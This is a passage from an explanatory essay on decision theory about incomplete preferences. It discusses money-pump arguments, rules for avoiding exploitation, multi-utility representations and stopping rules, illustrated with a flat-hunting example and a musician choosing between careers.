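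Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument has the form of the ancient paradox of the heap. Adding one grain of sand never seems to turn a few grains into a heap, yet someone who keeps adding grains ends up with one. "Comparable with" may be vague in the same way, so many harmless-looking steps can lead to a false conclusion. Someone who believes in incomparability can also reject Chang's premise, because on that view a small rise must at some point take the law job from worse to incomparable.

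John Broome thinks that "better than" is itself vague, as "tall" is. If there were a range of law salaries for which it was simply false that either job was better, its edges would surely be blurred. Near the top of the range, it would be neither true nor false that law was better, but plainly false that the orchestra was. Broome holds that law must then be better, because there is some case for calling it better and none for calling the orchestra better. But then it would be true that law was better, and the edge would not be blurred. He concludes that it is indeterminate throughout the range which job is better. Critics have offered counterexamples to the inference that law must be better. If Broome is right, every way of making "better" precise gives a complete ranking and so allows a score, but nothing determines which ranking is correct.

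The musician may also not know which job they prefer. Someone who cannot tell which of two jars holds more beans still cannot tell after one bean is added, even though one jar does hold more. Chang replies with a case where the chooser seems to be the authority on which option is better. A person may judge that neither a cup of coffee nor a cup of tea tastes better to them, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. This reply is more convincing for taste than for careers, since people often misjudge what they would enjoy over many years.

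The difference affects whether further search helps. If the musician does not know their own preference, a month with the orchestra may reveal it, and could be worthwhile in the same way as viewing a flat. If the careers are incomparable, the month may teach them more about music without helping them choose. The musician has no simple way to tell beforehand which is true.

Experiments can show that people behave as if their preferences were incomplete, but not why. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, offered people real goods and let some of them pay a small cost to put off choosing. When those people did choose, they were generally more consistent than people who could not put it off. The standard model with complete preferences explained their behaviour less well than a model in which people choose only when one option is clearly best. But someone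 who was merely unsure would also have reason to pay for a delay.

### Trading down in two steps

A chooser with incomplete preferences can take either of two options when neither is better, but a series of such choices can leave them worse off. Suppose the flat hunter has A, which scores (9, 3) for space and quiet, and cannot compare it with B, which scores (6, 5). They swap A for B, since B is no worse. They are then offered a third flat, which scores (9, 2). They cannot compare this with B either, so they swap again. A dominates the flat they now have, which is equally spacious but less quiet.

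Philosophers call this a money pump, because a trader could profit by repeatedly buying the better option and selling back the worse one. But this hunter isn't forced to make the swaps. If they toss a coin whenever neither flat is better, they make both swaps only one time in four. The trader may also end up having only exchanged B for A. Gustafsson accepts in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that this version is too weak, and builds one in which every step that matters is forced.

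He first argues that the hunter should be cautious. Suppose they know from the start that swapping A for B will bring an offer of the (9, 2) flat for B. Gustafsson relies on these premises:

1. It is irrational to swap A for B and then B for the (9, 2) flat, if the hunter knew about both offers.
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the chooser's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
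3. Whether a choice is rational depends on the options still open, not on those already lost.
4. Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the chooser actually goes on to do.

The third premise implies that the second swap is not irrational, because A is gone and neither remaining flat is better than the other. The first two premises then imply that the first swap is the mistake. The fourth implies that it is a mistake even if the hunter would later have kept B. The hunter should therefore keep A whenever giving it up could lead to a worse version of it, unless B is better than that worse version.

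This caution protects the hunter from the two swaps but creates a different problem. The hunter has A and knows that four offers may follow. Accepting any of them ends the series, and refusing all four keeps A.

| Offer | Flat offered in place of A | Result of refusing | What the cautious hunter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (9, 2) | Offer 2 | Accepts |
| 2 | (9, 1) | Offer 3 | May accept or refuse |
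| 3 | (6, 5), which is B | Offer 4 | Accepts |
| 4 | (6, 4) | Keeps A | May accept or refuse |

The hunter reasons backwards from the last offer. At the fourth offer, neither A nor the (6, 4) flat is better, so they might end up with either. If they refused the third offer, they would risk ending up with the (6, 4) flat, which is worse than B, and could not get anything better than B, so they would accept B. The second offer is then a choice between the (9, 1) flat and B, which could go either way. If they refused the first offer, they would risk ending up with the (9, 1) flat and could not get anything better than the (9, 2) flat. The hunter accepts the (9, 2) flat, although refusing every offer would have kept A.

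The argument also assumes that the hunter reasons backwards in this way and that such a series of offers is possible. Another premise is that swapping something for a worse version is irrational when one could knowingly have kept the original without losing anything, and that preferences are irrational if they force an otherwise rational person to do so. The argument also requires that a gap between two options remain when either one is made slightly worse. Gustafsson distinguishes a gap from indifference on the grounds that a gap remains when at least one of the options is made slightly worse, and argues that the difficulty of comparing two options should be symmetrical.

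He concludes that rational preferences are complete. This requires only that people be disposed to rank any two options when they compare them, not that they have already ranked every pair, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the musician should have some ranking of law and music, not which ranking to have.

### Never going below an earlier option

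Elliott Thornley rejects this argument in his essay *There are no coherence theorems*, which questions whether advanced AI systems must act as if they had a single utility function. He proposes that a chooser should never take an option they like less than one they already turned down.

This rule prevents both traps. In the first, a hunter who gave up A for B would refuse the (9, 2) flat. In the second, a hunter who refused B at the third offer would refuse the (6, 4) flat at the fourth and keep A, so refusing the third offer no longer risks anything worse than B. At the second offer, the hunter would refuse the (9, 1) flat, having already turned down (9, 2). Refusing the first offer then leads to A or B, neither of which is worse than (9, 2), so the hunter has no reason to accept the (9, 2) flat.

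Thornley also argues that the rule never requires anyone to act against a preference. Suppose a chooser gave up A and now faces options X and Y. The rule forbids X because X is worse than A, but the chooser prefers X to Y. If the chooser's preferences are transitive, Y is also worse than A, so a chooser who looked ahead would not have given up A.

The proof assumes that the chooser knew what offers were coming, which a flat hunter seldom does. Suppose the hunter rejects A because quieter flats usually turn up, but the only flats that follow are (8, 2) and (7, 1). A dominates both, so the rule forbids taking either, yet the hunter may well prefer (8, 2) to having no home. When offers are unknown in advance, the rule needs an exception for cases where every remaining option is worse than an earlier one.

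*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives a more formal version for whole plans. The chooser considers the plans that are acceptable now and picks one that was never strictly worse than any of the others. The paper proves that someone who follows this rule never carries out a plan worse than another they could have followed. The result also covers uncertain outcomes, as long as the chooser can describe the possibilities in advance. It therefore applies to a hunter who knows the odds of each kind of flat, but not to one who is surprised by the market.

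### Whether the past should matter

Thornley's rule conflicts with Gustafsson's third premise. Suppose two hunters both have A and can swap it for the (6, 4) flat, but one has just turned down B and the other has never seen it. They have the same preferences and the same two options, yet the rule forbids only the first to swap. Gustafsson objects that the lost chance of B is a sunk cost. The first hunter's reason for avoiding the (6, 4) flat was that they could have had B instead, and that reason no longer applies once B is gone. Adam Elga made a similar objection in 2010.

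Gustafsson also considers a chooser who dislikes being exploited and counts the exploitation as part of the outcome. He thinks it is irrational to care about being exploited for its own sake once the better option is gone.

Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, defends a role for the past with a puzzle that Brian Hedden introduced. One box contains tickets for a safari and the other tickets for a diving holiday, and you cannot compare the two holidays. On Monday you put $50 in one of the boxes, and on Tuesday you take one box home. The $50 is too little to settle the choice, so on Tuesday either box seems permissible. But if you take the box without the money, you could have had the same holiday and $50 as well. You cannot rule this out on Monday, because it can happen whichever box you put the money in.

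Bradley's answer distinguishes choosing from picking. When one option is best, present preferences settle the choice and the past is irrelevant. Otherwise the chooser still has to pick, and some ways of picking are more sensible than others. Putting money in the safari box commits you to taking that box if nothing counts against it on Tuesday. Bradley compares this with exercise, where a person may have no strong reason to exercise on a particular Tuesday yet benefit from a policy of exercising regularly.

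This answers part of Gustafsson's objection. The two hunters have different commitments, and the first can keep theirs without choosing anything they consider worse. But Gustafsson holds that only present options can make a choice irrational. If so, the hunter has no reason to follow a policy now just because it would have been useful earlier.

Other philosophers suggest that choosing changes the chooser's preferences. On this view, someone who puts money in the safari box comes to prefer the safari with $50 to the diving holiday. Gustafsson replies that if people must change their preferences to avoid a money pump, the original preferences were at fault. Bradley objects that a decision as small as putting money in a box need not change anyone's opinion of diving.

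A simpler policy needs no record of past offers. Mandler (2025) argues in *The Rationality of Choice* that people can protect themselves by keeping what they have unless they are offered something unambiguously better. A hunter who follows this policy keeps A through both traps. The two hunters also act alike, because the policy depends only on what they have now.

*Choices Without Preferences* compares this policy with others in a simulation. Each simulated chooser held two goods with two traits each, and one good was better than another only if it dominated the other. Over 50 rounds, the choosers received random offers to swap one of their goods. When neither good was better, some chose at random, some kept what they had, and some followed precedents set by their own earlier choices. The researchers compared two choosers at a time, gave both the same offers, and ran each comparison a million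 times.

Choosers who followed precedents never ended up with clearly worse goods than the other two groups. They did clearly better than those who kept what they had, but in only 0.34 per cent of runs. This small advantage depended on memory. When each precedent had a 1 per cent chance of being forgotten in each round, those who kept what they had sometimes did better, and when the chance was 10 per cent, their advantage was much larger. Someone who has viewed thirty flats without taking notes may do better with the simpler policy.

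The policy of keeping what one has works for swaps, where the chooser always holds something, but someone who is searching may have nothing to keep. For a person looking for a home, keeping what they have could mean staying in their present one or continuing to look. If they must move out, they cannot stay, and they cannot keep looking indefinitely. A search without recall requires a separate decision about when to stop.

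Precedents can also gradually produce a score. The researchers suggest that a chooser could remember only the range of weights that fits their past choices. A and B tie when the weight on space is 0.4, so taking A over B limits the weight to 0.4 or more. An arbitrary choice of B over A would instead limit it to 0.4 or less, which commits the hunter to choosing C over B, even if they have never compared the two.

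John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents* that choosers with incomplete preferences will tend to commit themselves in ways that make their preferences complete. Thornley answered that they had considered only short-sighted choosers, who refuse any offer that ranks lower on one of their utility functions. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* distinguishes following a plan from preferring it. A mule that cannot compare hay with water may pick the hay at random, and an observer can then predict where it will go, but the mule still does not prefer the hay. If options appear that the chooser did not foresee, earlier picks can restrict later ones, but the article proves that this restriction has a limit and that some sets of options always remain unranked.

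### Utility functions that must all agree

Economists have a way to represent incomplete preferences without forcing them into one score. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that a single utility function can still respect every preference that an incomplete chooser has, but it also ranks options that the chooser does not. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed how a set of utility functions can avoid this. If U is the set, the chooser finds x at least as good as y exactly when

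$$E[u(x)] \ge E[u(y)] \quad \text{for every } u \text{ in } U$$

Here E[u(x)] is the average score of x under the function u, so x can be a gamble. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets such a chooser as a group of people who each have complete preferences and must be unanimous.

Two functions are enough to represent the musician's preferences. Suppose one gives the orchestra 4, the law job 6 and the better-paid law job 7, while the other gives them 8, 4 and 5. Both functions score the better-paid law job above the original, but they put law and music in opposite orders, with or without the pay rise. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument.

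For the flats, suppose the hunter is sure only that space deserves a weight between 0.3 and 0.7.

| Flat | Score if space has weight 0.3 | Score if space has weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| A (9, 3) | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| B (6, 5) | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| C (1, 10) | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| (9, 2) | 4.1 | 6.9 |

A scores above the (9, 2) flat at every weight in the range, so it is better. Every other pair changes order somewhere in the range, so neither flat in the pair is better. If the hunter narrowed the range to between 0.5 and 0.7, A would beat B and C at every weight. If the range ran from 0 to 1, one flat would be better than another only if it dominated the other, as in the Pareto secretary problem. The width of the range therefore represents how undecided the hunter is.

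The set of functions does not by itself determine which flats the hunter may take. B still does not come first at any weight, but neither A nor C beats it at every weight. A rule that allows only flats that come first under at least one function excludes B, while a rule that allows any flat unless another beats it under every function includes B. Bradley argues for leaving room for compromises like B. B would come first under a function that multiplies the marks, but the hunter would need a reason to add that function to the set.

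### Two thresholds for stopping

The hunter is at B again, with no way back and one last flat that is equally likely to be A or C. If w is the weight on space, waiting is worth 6.5 − 1.5w on average, and B is worth 5 + w. Waiting is better if w is below 0.6 and worse if w is above it. Since the hunter's range includes weights on both sides of 0.6, neither waiting nor taking B is better.

Among other flats with a mark of 5 for quiet, the hunter should take any that scores at least 8.5 for space, because stopping is then at least as good as waiting at every weight in the range. They should go on if the flat scores below about 5.6 for space, because waiting is then better at every weight. Between these two thresholds, the hunter's preferences do not determine whether to stop, whereas a hunter with a single score would have only one threshold.

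Someone who continues whenever stopping is not clearly better may search for too long. Gerasimou (2012), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, proposes a rule under which people choose an option only if nothing available is better and it is better than at least one alternative. Otherwise they may put off the choice. A hunter with recall who followed this rule would not choose among A, B and C, because none of them is better than another. If the (9, 2) flat then came up, the hunter could take A, which is better than the new flat, and the search would end because of a flat that nobody would want.

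A set of utility functions can also favour waiting when no possible result of waiting is better than the present option. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) raises this problem with trades of apples and oranges, and it can also arise in a flat search. Suppose the hunter is offered a flat with 5 for both traits, and the last flat is equally likely to be (9, 3) or (3, 9). Waiting averages 6 at every weight, so every function favours it over the certain 5. But the (9, 3) flat scores only 4.8 when the first trait has a weight of 0.3, and the (3, 9) flat scores only 4.8 when that weight is 0.7. The hunter therefore gives up the first flat knowing that they will not judge the next one better, whichever it is.

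It is hard to say whether this is a mistake. The hunter could wait only if at least one possible result was better than the present flat, but they would then turn down a gamble with a higher average at every weight they consider reasonable.

The hunter could also pick one weight from the range at the start and use it throughout. No other plan could then be better at every weight in the range, because none would be better at the chosen weight. But with a weight of 0.5 the hunter would leave B and wait for the last flat, while with 0.65 they would take B. Their preferences don't favour either weight.
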